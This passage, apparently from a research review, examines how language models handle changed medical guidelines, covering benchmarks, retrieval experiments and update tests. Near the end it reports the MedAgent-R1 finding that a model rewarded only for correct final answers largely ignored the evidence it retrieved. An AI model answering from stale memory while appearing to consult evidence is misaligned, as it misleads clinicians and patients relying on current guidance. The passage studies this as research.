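The format probably matters too. TempoMed-Bench shows the old and new recommendations side by side, so a model can compare them, which it can't do when asked for a bare verdict. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presented guideline recommendations one at a time, within patient descriptions. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated ones. So a model can do badly on guidelines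 too when it sees only one version. However, the researchers wrote the outdated versions themselves, so this result may reflect a tendency to agree with any plausible advice rather than a memory of old guidelines.

To test whether source or format explains the gap between reviews and guidelines, researchers could select treatments for which both a Cochrane review and a guideline had changed, then ask the same models about each change in both verdict and multiple-choice form. If format is responsible, models should give more outdated answers in the verdict form, whichever source the question came from. The gap between reviews and guidelines should remain in both formats if the source is responsible. The test would also need questions of the same age whose answers had not changed, to separate outdated knowledge from general difficulty.

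Testing whether repetition keeps old findings in the weights would require a training experiment. Zhao and Zhu's invented records would suit such an experiment well, because researchers could vary how often the old and new values appear while keeping everything else the same.

### When models can read current evidence

A developer can supply up-to-date text in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Vladika and colleagues tried this by adding the abstract of the first PubMed search result for each of the 512 changed questions. F1 scores against the latest verdicts rose for all five models tested, by 3.2 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 16.2 for Qwen, but the best score was only 42.2. The first search result was not necessarily the updated review, so some of the remaining errors may come from the search.

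More elaborate search tools had mixed effects on GPT-5's accuracy on TempoMed-Bench. ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical tools, raised it from 79.7% to 85.3% on current guidance and from 37.7% to 51.9% on historical guidance. Biomni, a biomedical research agent, lowered it from 79.7% to 76.6% on current guidance.

In one case, the model found the right guideline on a rare digestive tumour but still answered incorrectly. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflicts with other retrieved documents. That is plausible, since *Contradictions in Context* (2025) found that models' answers to health questions got worse when the retrieved documents contradicted one another. But the model may never have read the full recommendation, because the search record contains only the guideline's abstract and a few short excerpts, one of which mentions closer follow-up in the two years after drug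 treatment ends.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, removed the search step by giving 14 models an old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline and asking for the new recommendation. The test covered 1,709 changes. Of the answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, 98.0% reflected the direction of the change and 91.6% were clinically correct, but only 77.9% included every important part of the change.

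Answers in this test rarely repeated the old advice unchanged. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, wrongly kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, and an instruction to prioritize the new evidence reduced this to 4.3%. Outdated content was more common when a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) than when it had added a new one (3.0%). Since the old recommendation was in the prompt, the model may have copied it from there instead of recalling it. Most incomplete answers left out part of the new advice, such as which patients it applied to. These omissions can still be dangerous. In a sample of 300 answers, two physicians judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically incorrect.

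In experiments by Wu and colleagues, retrieval helped every model endorse current recommendations, but it made Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B worse at rejecting outdated ones. Combining retrieval with training that rewarded current advice over outdated advice gave the best overall results.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026) provides the clearest case of models keeping to stored answers. It tested a medical model that searched for evidence before answering. When training had rewarded only correct final answers, replacing the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text lowered accuracy by just 5.2 points, from 74.6% to 69.4%, so the model was answering mostly from its weights. A version trained to base its answers on the evidence lost 16.6 points when its evidence was replaced. Ignoring the evidence does little harm when the stored answer is right, but it would make a search useless for a guideline that had changed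 since training.
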